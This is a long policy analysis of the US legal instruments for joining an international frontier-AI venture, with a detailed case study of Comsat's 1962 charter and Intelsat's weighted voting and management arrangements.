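# US legal vehicles for joining a multinational AI venture: treaties, executive agreements and chartered corporations

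## How the United States commits itself to international ventures

Presidents ratify some international agreements as treaties after the Senate consents. They make far more as executive agreements, under a statute or on their own authority, and they also sign legally nonbinding declarations and memoranda. Congress has also used a private company, creating Comsat in 1962 to take part in a global communications satellite system.

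An agreement with allies to build frontier AI (the most capable models of the day, which take very large sums of money and a great deal of specialized hardware to train) would have to use one or more of these forms. Someone in the executive branch would sign it. Depending on the form, it would then need approval from as many as 67 senators, approval from majorities in both houses of Congress, or no approval outside the executive branch. Congress would have to provide any federal money, whichever form the President chose.

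### Four instruments

In international law, "treaty" covers every binding agreement between states, but US lawyers use the word only for agreements that go through the Senate under Article II of the Constitution (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*).

An Article II treaty is an international agreement that the President ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present consent. *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff, describes the process. The President sends the text to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee can report it to the full chamber or take no action. A treaty left in committee stays there even after a Congress ends. On the floor, senators can amend the text or attach reservations by simple majority, and only the final vote requires two-thirds. With all 100 senators present, 34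 opponents can block a treaty. The President cannot ratify without accepting the Senate's conditions, and any change to the text needs the other parties' consent, which could mean reopening negotiations in a venture with a dozen members.

A congressional-executive agreement is an executive agreement that Congress authorizes or approves by ordinary statute. The practice dates from 1792, when Congress let the Postmaster General make arrangements with foreign postmasters. Congress can act before or after negotiations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023). Congress used the CLOUD Act of 2018 to authorize future data-sharing agreements with countries that meet a detailed list of conditions. It approved the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement by statute after negotiators had settled the text. Congress can also do both, letting the President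 negotiate and sign an agreement but requiring a further vote before it takes effect.

When the President relies only on the constitutional powers of the office, the result is a sole executive agreement. The 1973 agreement that ended US participation in the Vietnam War was one. So, on the State Department's own account of its legal authority, was the 2025 agreement with Ukraine that set up a joint reconstruction investment fund. (Some executive agreements rest instead on a treaty that the Senate approved earlier, as with many arrangements for US bases abroad. A President could try to hang an AI venture on an existing defense treaty, though senators have disputed such readings before.)

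A non-binding instrument is a declaration or memorandum that creates no obligation under international law. The usual example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made political commitments on borders and human rights. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, points out that governments can conclude such instruments quickly and can usually withdraw from them immediately. A breach brings no legal sanction, but it can do a government considerable political damage.

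| Instrument | Who must approve it | Does it bind internationally? | Does it change US law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of senators present; the President then ratifies | Yes | Self-executing provisions rank with federal statutes; the rest need a statute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses, by ordinary statute, before or after signature | Yes | As far as the accompanying statute provides |
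| Sole executive agreement | The President | Yes | Unsettled outside a few fields, such as settling claims against foreign governments |
| Non-binding instrument | The executive branch | No | No |

Article II treaties and executive agreements have the same status under international law, according to a 2026 draft posted on The ALI Adviser by the American Law Institute, a private body whose restatements of US law carry weight with judges. A sole executive agreement signed by the President therefore binds the United States internationally as much as a treaty approved by 67 senators. But an ally that obtains one has no assurance that Congress will pass the laws or provide the money needed to carry it out.

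No firm rule determines which international agreements must go to the Senate as treaties. Opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued that it required a two-thirds Senate vote, but in 2001 a federal appeals court declined to decide, treating the matter as a political question. In practice, the State Department chooses through an internal process called Circular 175. Its eight factors include the risk to the nation as a whole, the need for new legislation, past practice with similar agreements, Congress's preference and the agreement's planned duration.

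The factors on that list would conflict for an AI venture. The venture could expose the whole country to risk and would probably need legislation, which are both reasons to involve Congress. But the United States has handled satellite launches with European partners by executive agreement, and a President could cite that as the nearest precedent. Presidents have traditionally made arms control agreements as treaties, however, and a 1961 statute generally bars the executive from obliging the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or further legislation. That statute might well apply if the partners promised to cap or give up certain military AI systems, though no court has had to decide whether an AI model counts as an armament.

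### How often each one is used

In the first 50 years under the Constitution, the federal government made 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements. Between 1939 and 1989, according to a State Department count reproduced in The ALI Adviser, it made 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements. Treaties were under 6 percent of that total.

The most recent detailed count is in *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The State Department reported 311 unclassified agreements and instruments from October 2023 to March 2025. According to Hollis, 88 were non-binding, which leaves 223 binding ones. Those 223 may include a few Article II treaties as well as executive agreements, because the reporting law now covers treaties once they are signed.

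Treaties have become rare. The Senate approved an average of just over 15 a year between 1930 and 1999, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. As of August 2026, the latest treaty action listed on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page was dated January 14, 2025, and concerned legal assistance in criminal cases with the United Arab Emirates.

Presidents usually have some authority from Congress when they commit the United States to an international agreement. One study of agreements from 1946 to 1972 found that 88.3 percent rested at least partly on a statute, and only 5.5 percent on executive authority alone. Statutes are still the authority the State Department cites most often for executive agreements. The statute is often a broad law that Congress passed years earlier with other cases in mind.

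### Signing, ratifying, implementing, paying

Signing an agreement is usually the first of four separate steps the United States takes to join an international venture, and the venture can stall at any of them.

Before an official signs a binding agreement, the agency in charge must consult the State Department and show its legal authority through the Circular 175 procedure. Some agreements take effect on signature, but many important ones do not, and some that presidents sign never take effect for the United States.

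The Senate's vote on an Article II treaty only permits ratification. The President still has to ratify the treaty, normally by depositing a formal instrument with whoever keeps it. An executive agreement needs some equivalent act of consent once the parties have met their domestic requirements. After either step, the United States has an obligation that other states can invoke.

The obligation may still be unenforceable in US courts. A treaty provision is self-executing if US courts apply it without a further statute. Courts decide this from the treaty's text and any conditions the Senate attached, an approach the Supreme Court set out in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). If a provision is not self-executing, existing federal and state law stays unchanged until Congress acts. Lower courts have also held or suggested that provisions to spend money, raise revenue or create crimes can never be self-executing,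 because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress. An AI treaty might oblige each member to punish the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The United States would be bound to do so, but prosecutors could bring no new charge until Congress enacted the offense.

Any U.S. payment requires an appropriation, a statute that lets officials draw money from the Treasury. Congress can authorize a program in one law and then appropriate nothing for it in the next. A federal judge wrote in 1925 that treaties requiring payments "were ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury". During the dispute over the Jay Treaty with Britain in the 1790s, Alexander Hamilton argued that the House has a duty to fund a treaty already in force, and James Madison disagreed. No court has settled the question. If Congress refuses to appropriate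 the money, Mulligan notes, the United States may be in default under international law. Allies sharing the cost of a multi-year AI project would face the risk of U.S. nonpayment under any of the binding forms.

### What Congress gets to see

Presidents can make sole executive agreements and non-binding instruments without asking Congress, so Congress has tried to ensure that it is at least told about them. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the Secretary of State to send Congress every executive agreement within 60 days of its taking effect, but did not cover non-binding agreements. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, quotes the legal scholars Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, who judged that most of the consequential international agreements of three successive administrations were non-binding. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was probably the best known.

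Congress amended the act in December 2022, and the changes took effect in September 2023. Each month the Secretary of State must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of every international agreement and every "qualifying" non-binding instrument that officials concluded the month before, with a description of the legal authority for each. A second report follows when the agreement or instrument takes effect. Agencies must send the text to the State Department within 15 days of signature. The department must publish it within 120 days of the date it takes effect, with exceptions for classified material and certain military matters.

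According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a non-binding instrument qualifies if officials could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of one of the two committees has written to the Secretary about it. The ranking member is the senior member from the minority party, so a single opposition legislator can force disclosure, as happened in April 2025 with the arrangements for detaining deportees in El Salvador. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) directs officials judging significance to consider, among other things, whether an instrument has budgetary effects, needs changes to US law or presents a new risk for the entire nation. A plan to build frontier AI with foreign governments would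 very likely meet that test.

A non-binding instrument for the venture might never have to meet the act's disclosure requirement, because the act exempts any such instrument that officials sign or carry out under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. Under the regulation, the exemption applies even if the committee's chair or ranking member requests the instrument by letter, so they cannot use the act to obtain it. The gap is large. The Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* cites the same three scholars' report that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to their records lawsuit.

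Whether a nonbinding AI agreement must be reported to Congress would depend largely on which department signed it. The exemption depends on the legal authority behind an instrument, not its subject. For example, the State Department has reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI, citing the President's Article II powers. A memorandum between the Pentagon and an allied defense ministry to pool computing power and train a model together could fall outside the act, while the same text from the Commerce Department would go to Congress within weeks. The exemption does not cover binding agreements, which officials must report even when they are secret. The State Department delivers classified texts to Congress on paper.

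Reporting also gives Congress no veto. Congress receives the first report only after an agreement is signed, and under the regulation the agreement remains legally valid even if an agency fails to comply. GAO found that 90 of the 311 items reached Congress late, and one agreement from early November 2024 arrived at the end of the following March. Hollis thinks compliance has worsened since then, and Lawfare, a legal publication, has sued over agreements that the government has not published. Congress has stronger tools, but they require legislation. It can withhold funds, as it did in the late 1980s for agreements that arrived late, or pass a "report-and-wait" law, which keeps an agreement from taking effect until Congress has had a set time to consider it.

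### Companies, and what it means to control one

The four instruments can commit the United States to a venture, but the venture also needs an organization to hire engineers, buy chips and own the results. The United States can supply its part of that organization through a chartered corporation, a company whose creation, board and duties Congress sets by statute. Such a company can raise private capital and sign commercial contracts, which suits an industry where private firms hold most of the expertise.

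A charter cannot serve as an international agreement, however. Under the federal regulation, only states, their agencies and intergovernmental organizations can be parties to an international agreement, and an arrangement governed solely by US law does not count as one. Foreign governments could buy shares in an American AI company and receive seats on its board, but their rights would rest on a US statute that a later Congress could rewrite. To bind the United States itself, they would need an international agreement in addition to the charter. The regulation's examples of what such an agreement might cover come close to describing a multinational AI venture: substantial funding commitments beyond a single fiscal year, and continuing scientific cooperation that includes pooling data.

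Partners in a company of this kind would ask for control, which can mean at least three things that a negotiator needs to distinguish. The first is votes on the board, which decide budgets, the admission of new members and perhaps whether to release a model. The second is the power to run daily operations, including choosing staff, scheduling training runs and setting security rules. The third is physical possession of the technology, which for AI means the data centers and above all the model weights.

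Different parties can hold the votes in a venture, operate it and possess the model weights. A group of allies might hold enough votes to block a budget while an American contractor ran every training run on American soil, or partners with few votes might each receive a copy of the weights. The founding agreement or charter fixes the votes, a management contract usually settles who operates the venture, and possession depends largely on where the servers are and which country's export and secrecy laws apply there. A government that leaves the venture loses its votes and its place in the management contract, but if it has the weights on its own servers, it can keep running the model.

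## Comsat, the private company Congress created in 1962

Congress authorized Comsat, the Communications Satellite Corporation, in August 1962, two years before other governments joined the global satellite system. A single statute determined who would sit on the company's board, who could run it, who could buy its shares and how far federal agencies could direct it.

The United States could charter Comsat before inviting other countries into a satellite system because it had the technology. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could then launch satellites, and only the United States looked able to build a system that other developed countries would join (Lyall, 1996, *Privatisation and International Telecommunications Organisations*). An American government with a similar lead in AI might also be tempted to charter a company first and invite its allies to join afterward.

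### The dispute over ownership

AT&T made the government consider who should own communications satellites. The company dominated American telephone service and had a near monopoly on international calls. In 1960 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, for permission to launch an experimental satellite. The government had no policy for responding, according to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*. President Eisenhower's last budget contained no federal money for communications satellite research and relied on a private company to spend $10 million instead. That company was to be AT&T, according to Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the Space Council, a White House advisory body (Safely, *Interview with Edward C. Welsh*, 1984).

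President Kennedy put the $10 million into the federal budget and in May 1961 asked Congress for another $50 million. The following month he asked Lyndon Johnson, the council's chairman, for a government-wide policy on bringing satellites into use (Kennedy 1961, *Letter to the Vice President*).

In *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, the economist Levin (1965) describes how the Defense Department saw satellites as a military resource, while the State Department saw them as a way to speed up development in poorer countries. The FCC saw satellites as another kind of cable, which should belong to the companies that already ran cables. Both the FCC and NASA recommended limiting ownership to common carriers, the regulated companies that carry calls and telegrams for the public.

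The Justice Department objected most strongly. Lee Loevinger, head of its Antitrust Division, told the COMSAT History Project that the division opposed any private monopoly the government could prevent. According to Welsh, the Defense and State departments were satisfied with the broader private ownership his drafting group proposed. The group considered government ownership but dropped it, partly because its members were sure Congress would vote it down.

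Congress considered three plans in 1962, according to Quest's *Commercial Space* (2025). Senator Estes Kefauver wanted public ownership, Senator Robert Kerr wanted the carriers to take the lead, and Kennedy proposed a new company under federal oversight. Nicholas Katzenbach, the Justice Department lawyer who suggested Kennedy's plan, explained the reasoning in *Interview with Nicholas Katzenbach* (Seavey, 1985). He said the carriers' bill would have given them something of great value, because federal rockets and federally funded research had made the satellites possible. He thought Kefauver's bill was a good proposal intellectually but had no chance of passing, which left the option of selling shares to the public.

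Kennedy (1962), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, called the satellite system "a government-created monopoly" and argued that the government could not in good conscience reserve it for a few existing companies. But he was impressed by the argument that carriers could charge less for satellite calls if they could add their satellite investment to their rate base, the invested capital on which regulators let them earn a return. They could then spread the cost of the unprofitable early years across all their customers. Kennedy's bill therefore offered carriers a separate class of stock that counted toward the rate base but had no votes and paid no dividends.

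Kerr thought this was too little. He told Katzenbach over lunch that carriers with no real stake would oppose the company and buy no capacity from it. The two agreed to split the voting shares equally between the carriers and the public. Kerr then called in Katzenbach and AT&T's general counsel, Horace Moulton, to settle the wording of the provisions. Moulton later sat on Comsat's first elected board.

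Kefauver, Wayne Morse and a few other senators filibustered the compromise. Under the rules of the time, ending the debate took two-thirds of the senators voting. The charter needed only a simple majority to pass, but the filibuster meant it first needed almost the same two-thirds vote as an Article II treaty. Ending debate on most bills now takes 60 votes. The bill passed the Senate by 66 to 11 and the House by 354 to 9. The House accepted the Senate's text unchanged to avoid a second filibuster, and Katzenbach conceded that some provisions stayed vague as a result.

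### What the charter said

Congress declared a policy of building a commercial satellite system with other countries in section 102 of the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*. It required US participation to be "in the form of a private corporation, subject to appropriate governmental regulation". The same section left the government free to set up separate systems for its unique needs or in the national interest, so the Pentagon did not have to depend on Comsat.

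Section 301 authorized a for-profit company that "will not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government". The Supreme Court held in *Lebron* (1995), a case about Amtrak, that such a label does not settle every constitutional question. The company would follow the District of Columbia's ordinary corporation law unless the act said otherwise. Congress expressly reserved the right to repeal, alter or amend the act at any time.

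Under section 302, the President appointed the incorporators with the Senate's consent, and they served as the first board until the shareholders could elect one. He also had to approve the articles of incorporation. Kennedy named 13 incorporators, including bankers, lawyers, company executives and a union official. The company came into existence on February 1, 1963.

Section 303 gave the permanent board 15 directors, all of them US citizens:

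- The President appointed three, with the Senate's consent, for three-year terms.
- The carriers that owned stock elected six each year.
- All the other shareholders elected the remaining six.

No carrier could vote for more than three board candidates. That clause was aimed at AT&T, which could fill at most a fifth of the seats however much stock it bought. Officers had to be US citizens and could not draw a salary from anyone else.

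Participants later disagreed about the origin of the idea for presidentially appointed directors. Katzenbach remembered them as a remedy for a conflict of interest, since the carriers on the board would be both Comsat's customers and its competitors. Welsh said they were Senator Kerr's idea, and had testified against them because they blurred the line between a private company and a public one. The act gave each of the three directors one ordinary vote and no veto. The first three were George Meany, a labor leader, Frederic Donner, the chairman of General Motors, and Clark Kerr, a university president.

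Section 304 of the act gave every share a vote and capped the price of the first shares at $100 each. The act reserved half of each issue for carriers approved by the FCC and barred the carriers as a group from owning more than half the company. No other shareholder, or group of affiliated shareholders, could own more than 10 percent. Foreign citizens, companies and governments together could hold up to 20 percent of the shares that the carriers did not own, which came to a tenth of the company if the carriers took their full half.

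Section 305 of the act authorized Comsat to build, own and operate a satellite system by itself or "in conjunction with foreign governments or business entities". Comsat could therefore form partnerships abroad, but the act contained almost nothing about what form they should take.

### How the government could steer the company

The act set aside no shares for the federal government, so the government's influence rested on powers written into the statute. Section 201(a)(4) required the President to supervise Comsat's dealings with foreign governments and international bodies as needed to keep them consistent with US foreign policy. It did not specify whether supervision included giving orders. Congress was more explicit in 1978, when it gave Comsat a similar role in a maritime satellite organization and authorized the President to issue instructions to the company.

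Section 402 was weaker because it did not oblige Comsat to take the State Department's advice. Comsat had to notify the department whenever it entered business negotiations with a foreign or international body and keep it informed throughout. The department had to advise Comsat on foreign policy and, if asked, help in the talks. If Comsat refused the advice, the government could use the President's supervision or go to court. Section 403, in the original text reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency, let the Attorney General seek a court order against any conduct inconsistent with the purposes declared in section 102.

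The FCC had the most detailed powers. Comsat was a common carrier by law, so the commission regulated its rates as it did AT&T's. It also approved the satellites' technical characteristics, licensed ground stations, enforced competitive bidding rules and could order the company to expand its facilities. After the first share sale, Comsat needed the commission's permission to issue more stock or borrow money. If the Secretary of State advised that service to a particular foreign point was in the national interest, the commission had to begin proceedings to require it.

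Comsat also depended on NASA for launches, which the agency was to provide "on a reimbursable basis". Levin pointed out that this phrase left the price open. NASA might charge the full cost of a rocket or less, with or without overhead and a share of the government's development costs.

Levin judged this system of supervision more comprehensive and complex than any before it, and more extensive than that of ordinary carriers. Some critics at the time complained that the act gave several agencies overlapping duties without coordinating them properly. An AI company with a similar charter might have to answer to the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as well as the State Department, and the same complaint would probably arise sooner.

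### The 1962 text and the later one

The government also publishes the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* as amended through 2018, but a reader who relies on that version alone will get several of the original terms wrong.

| Subject | 1962 text | Amended compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the board | Three, six and six directors, with no total given | "Fifteen" directors |
| Elected seats | Always six for carriers and six for other shareholders | A sliding scale that follows the carriers' share of the stock |
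| Stock set aside for carriers | Half of each issue | None, though the 50 percent ceiling remains |
| Price of the first shares | At most $100 | No limit |
| Reports to Congress | From the President, the FCC and the company | From the company only |
| Right to amend or repeal | Section 301 | Section 302 |

The first two changes date from March 1969. Under the new scale, the carriers kept six seats only while they owned at least 45 percent of the stock. Below that they lost seats in steps, and below 8 percent they elected no separate directors. By the end of 1972 they held about 30 percent, which entitled them to three seats and the other shareholders to nine.

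The Senate passed the 1969 amendment on January 31, and it became law on March 12. In under six weeks, by ordinary statute, Congress had changed who would control half the elected seats on the board of a company with more than 100,000 shareholders. A foreign government that had bought shares in Comsat would have had no say in the change. (The compilation still prints sections 303 and 304, but both lost their effect in 2000, when Congress was winding up Comsat's special status.)

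### $200 million without an appropriation

Comsat was first funded by a $5 million line of credit from commercial banks. On June 2, 1964, it offered 10 million shares at $20 each, and the issue was oversubscribed on the first day, according to Comsat's own tenth-anniversary history. The sale raised about $196 million after costs. Half the shares went to over 130,000 individual shareholders and half to 163 carriers.

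Congress appropriated none of this capital. Whalen writes that $200 million then seemed enough for dozens of satellites in medium orbits. Comsat instead chose a much higher orbit, where each satellite stays above the same part of the Earth and a few can cover the globe. Katzenbach recalled that these satellites also cost far less than anyone had predicted.

Comsat's investors took a risk, and they received no dividend until 1970. Welsh's group had first proposed a price of $1,000 a share to keep people of modest means out of a speculative stock, but Kennedy cut it so that ordinary people could buy shares.

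Public money helped Comsat before and after the share sale. NASA had paid Hughes Aircraft about $4 million for three experimental satellites, according to Quest, and Comsat then ordered its first satellite from Hughes. Once the system was running, much of its early traffic came from NASA's communications network. Private investors paid for the stage in between, when Comsat bought satellites and built ground stations.

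If Congress chartered a company for an AI venture, as it did with Comsat, the President might not have to ask for construction money, provided investors expected a return. Congress would still have to appropriate money for federal research, security and purchases of the company's services.

### The charge of a giveaway

Kefauver and Morse had allies outside the Senate. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation* lists Representative Emanuel Celler, a union of telecommunications workers, and the communications scholars Dallas Smythe and Herbert Schiller. Loevinger also sided with them, even though he was serving in the Justice Department. The opponents feared that private ownership would give business more control over the public airwaves. Morse accepted that a private monopoly could run the satellites but doubted that it would do so in the public interest.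 Their strongest argument was that taxpayers had paid for the rockets and much of the research, while private shareholders would collect the profits.

Kennedy answered that the benefits would be spread widely. In his *Remarks Upon Signing the Communications Satellite Act* (1962), he said that no single company or group would have the power to dominate the corporation, and that the public, the industry and the government would all have a voice in it. Welsh gave the more practical answer that satellites looked unprofitable at first, so without federal backing a company might have started years later or never, and the administration wanted to be ahead of the Soviet Union.

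Kennedy's answer on monopoly holds up fairly well. AT&T owned about 2.9 million of the 10 million shares at the end of 1972 and was still limited to three board seats. His answer on public investment is weaker. The act made Comsat pay for its launches but put no price on the research the government had already done. Any public return on that research had to come through cheaper calls, since the FCC was supposed to make sure satellite savings lowered rates. Comsat's charge to carriers for a voice channel between the United States and Western Europe started at $4,200 a month in 1965, and the company had cut it twice by the early 1970s. The public therefore got some return, though nobody had calculated beforehand how much it was owed.

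### One American participant, and no foreign directors

The charter gave the United States a single participant in the satellite system, so foreign governments knew whom to deal with and US officials had one company to regulate, supervise and, if necessary, sue. However, Levin reported doubts about whether the United States could disclaim responsibility for Comsat's actions overseas when the President had appointed three of its directors.

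The charter gave foreign partners very little. They could own shares, but under the 1962 rules they could have elected at most one director. The articles had to provide for cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on a single candidate. With six seats to fill, a bloc needs just over a seventh of the votes to be sure of one. Foreign holders at their ceiling of a fifth could have managed that but not a second seat. Their director would have had to be an American, as would every officer of the company. An AI charter copied from this one would let allies invest but bar their citizens from the board and management.

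Welsh admitted that the drafters had not specified whether foreign countries would own part of the satellite system or only their own ground stations. Other governments feared a system that belonged entirely to the United States. The US government at first thought Comsat might sign bilateral deals with them, but the Europeans negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organization, with Comsat as its American member.

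## Intelsat's agreements and Comsat's double role as member and manager

The European governments got the international organization they wanted through two agreements, both opened for signature in Washington on August 20, 1964. Governments signed the first, while communications bodies, including Comsat for the United States, signed the second, known as the Special Agreement. The members formed Intelsat, which began as a consortium and later became a separate legal entity.

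### Two agreements tied together

Both texts appear in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each government could sign the Special Agreement itself or name a public or private body to do so. France signed as a government, Britain named its Postmaster General, and Japan named a company. Domestic law governed relations between a government and the body it named, so the other members had no say in how the US government supervised Comsat.

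The government agreement set out the aims, voting, and terms for joining and leaving. The Special Agreement covered payments, contracts and inventions. Members jointly owned the satellites and their control equipment, in proportion to what each had paid toward an estimated cost of $200 million. The American share was $122 million, which Comsat could cover from its stock sale that June without an appropriation.

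Members' financial risk was limited. No member had to pay more than its share of the original estimate, and the members had to hold a special conference before total contributions could exceed $300 million. A government could leave on three months' notice, but the body it had named as its signatory had to leave too and still owed money for contracts already placed. Comsat therefore could not have stayed in Intelsat if the US government had withdrawn.

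### Why the Senate did not vote

France, Italy and Denmark signed the government agreement subject to ratification, but the United States signed without that condition. Two unconditional signatures were enough to bring the agreement into force, and it took effect the same day. The executive branch treated this agreement and its 1971 replacement as executive agreements and sent neither to the Senate for consent.

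*The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* (Rein and Frank, 1989) sets out the legal case for doing so. Bert Rein was a deputy assistant secretary of state from 1970 to 1973, while the United States was concluding the second set of agreements. He and Carl Frank argued that Congress had authorized both sets in advance through the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, and that they were therefore congressional-executive agreements, with the same force in US law as a treaty. They cited the American Law Institute's restatement of foreign relations law and a 1912 Supreme Court decision that treated an agreement of this kind as a "treaty" under a statute on appeals.

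Rein and Frank called the 1962 act an "express prior congressional mandate", a stronger description than the act's wording supports. Several provisions in the text published by the U.S. Congress do give it some support. Sections 102 and 305 anticipated a system built with other countries, and section 201(a)(5) required the President to ensure "timely arrangements" for foreign participation.

But no section of the act authorized the President to conclude an international agreement, join an international organization or accept a voting formula. Rein and Frank also read section 201(a) as permission to call a diplomatic conference, though the section does not mention one. The act describes talks with foreigners in section 402 as "business negotiations" conducted by the company. Congress was far more specific in 1978 about Inmarsat, the maritime satellite organization. It named the organization,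 declared that the United States would take part, and authorized Comsat to sign its operating agreement.

The better reading is that Congress expressly ordered some kind of international arrangement and only implied the power to conclude one. That inference is reasonable, because a President could hardly ensure foreign participation without agreeing terms with foreign governments. Congress also went along with the result, passing a law in 1985 that reaffirmed US support for Intelsat. In 1988 a federal appeals court referred to the "Intelsat Treaty" without questioning its status.

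The 1962 act set no minimum for American control, so the executive branch could rely on it in 1964 for an agreement that gave the United States a majority of the votes. It could rely on the act again in 1971 for an agreement that ended that majority, without needing Congress to approve the change.

### Counting the votes

Intelsat used weighted voting. Each member's votes in the governing body, the Interim Communications Satellite Committee, matched its quota, the percentage of the system's cost that it had agreed to pay. Negotiators based the quotas on the long-distance telephone traffic expected in 1968, which they estimated from existing cable traffic, so countries with few cables started with small quotas (Shifflet, 1985, *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT*).

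| Member | Quota, 1964 (percent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
| Ten smaller European members | 5.7 |

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which puts Intelsat forward as a pattern for an international project to build artificial general intelligence, gives the United States 60.1 percent at the start and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent. Neither figure matches the agreement. The annex lists 61.0 percent, and the 19 quotas in it add up to exactly 100. Countries that joined later could receive at most 17 percent between them, with every founder's quota shrinking in proportion. The American minimum was therefore 83 percent of 61, or 50.6 percent. Forethought's two numbers are also inconsistent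 with each other, because 83 percent of 60.1 is 49.9, which is less than half. (The minimum assumed that Comsat kept paying. If it had declined its part of any extra contributions, other members could have taken up the cost and the quota with it.)

Members had to try for unanimity first. If they failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary questions, and Comsat held that majority by itself. The only check was the quorum, which required members holding at least 8.5 non-American votes to be present.

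Fourteen kinds of decision needed a supermajority, including those on the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges to users and Comsat's pay as manager. The votes in favor had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5, which in 1964 meant a total of 73.5. If the committee had not decided within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for four of the fourteen, which covered the satellites for the first global network and the budgets, contracts and launches needed to get it running.

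| Members voting yes | Votes | At first (73.5 needed) | After 60 days, on the four matters (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and either France or West Germany | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| US, France and West Germany | 73.2 | Fails | Passes |
| US, UK and Canada | 73.15 | Fails | Passes |
| US, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| US and UK | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| Every member except the US | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

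The United States could veto any decision, since the other members together had only 39 votes. It needed allies to pass any of the fourteen decisions. Shifflet estimates that it needed about two other countries, but the only pairs with enough votes were Britain with France and Britain with West Germany.

European members had 30.5 votes combined and needed more than 26.5 to block an American proposal. The five largest had only 24.8, so they had to stay together and win over some of the smaller members. Even then, they could only delay the four decisions on the early network. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes combined, so after 60 days the United States could go ahead with their support alone. According to Forethought, the United States had demanded that these three countries join the talks as a counterweight to Europe.

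Forethought also concludes that the 12.5-vote margin meant at least some European votes were required. That was true only until newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4 percent of the quotas, when their votes and those of Canada, Australia and Japan could supply the 12.5. At the full 17 percent, this group would have had about 24 votes, nearly twice what the United States needed. Admitting new members could therefore remove the veto European governments had negotiated, without a change to the voting rules. Allies in an AI venture with similar rules would need to examine the admission clause as closely as the voting clause.

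The committee made most of its decisions unanimously, but the voting thresholds still mattered because everyone knew which proposals would pass in a vote.

### The member that was also the manager

Article VIII of the government agreement named Comsat as manager of the satellite system. Comsat designed, built and ran the system under the committee's general policies and specific decisions. It also drafted the annual budgets, recommended which satellites to buy and received the other members' payments. The committee could appoint outside technicians to help assess designs, but only with Comsat's agreement.

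Comsat chose the contractors unless the committee directed otherwise, and it signed the contracts in its own name. The committee set conditions for inviting bids on contracts above $125,000 and had to approve any contract above $500,000. When a contract needed approval, Comsat submitted its evaluation of the bids as manager and then cast 61 percent of the votes as a member. Shifflet found that the committee rarely overruled Comsat.

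Comsat had to earn a profit for its shareholders, provide competent and impartial management for the other members, and keep its foreign dealings consistent with US policy. These obligations could conflict. The supermajority rule gave some protection against the most obvious conflict, since Comsat could not approve its own management fee without other members' votes. The rule did less to offset Comsat's advantage as manager. Comsat's engineers and accounts staff knew the system far better than anyone else on the committee, and members complained that they had little chance to question its recommendations, especially on contracts.

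### What the partners complained about

Contracts caused the most resentment. Europeans had wanted Intelsat to distribute work in proportion to investment. Article X instead told the committee and Comsat to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread contracts among members only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. American companies were so far ahead that this seldom happened. Shifflet gives the foreign share of the contracts for each generation of satellites:

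- none for Intelsat I, which was under way before the agreements
- 2.3 percent for Intelsat II
- 4.6 percent for Intelsat III
- 36 percent for the first four Intelsat IV satellites, then under 10 percent for the next set, after complaints, mostly from Comsat, about delays and technical faults

Eurospace, the European aerospace industry's association, calculated in 1967 that Europe was supplying 28 percent of Intelsat's capital and receiving less than 4 percent of its spending. The comparison omits the telephone service and return on capital that European members also received. But several European governments had joined partly to build up their own satellite industries, and by that measure they were getting very little.

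They were also disappointed with their access to technology. Forethought lists free access to all inventions and technical data among the benefits of membership, but the Special Agreement let members use inventions from Intelsat contracts without paying royalties only for Intelsat's own equipment, and it excluded anything to do with rockets. US contractors also had to withhold information that the State Department's munitions control office considered militarily sensitive. Several members said in 1965 that Washington was using military secrecy as an excuse to protect its monopoly.

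These members had possible alternatives to Intelsat. France and West Germany began planning a regional satellite system, and Eurospace proposed one for Europe and North Africa. American officials objected that the world needed a single global system, but this position became harder to defend when Comsat proposed a separate domestic system for the United States.

### Who gave Comsat its instructions

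The 1962 act did not mention presidential instructions to Comsat, but Rein and Frank wrote that the government had "plenary power" to instruct the company on how Intelsat planned its system. The provision they cited lists the FCC's powers over rates, licenses and facilities but gives no general authority to direct Comsat's vote. By 2000 Congress assumed that such instructions existed, since it protected Comsat from liability for carrying out a "specific, written instruction of the United States".

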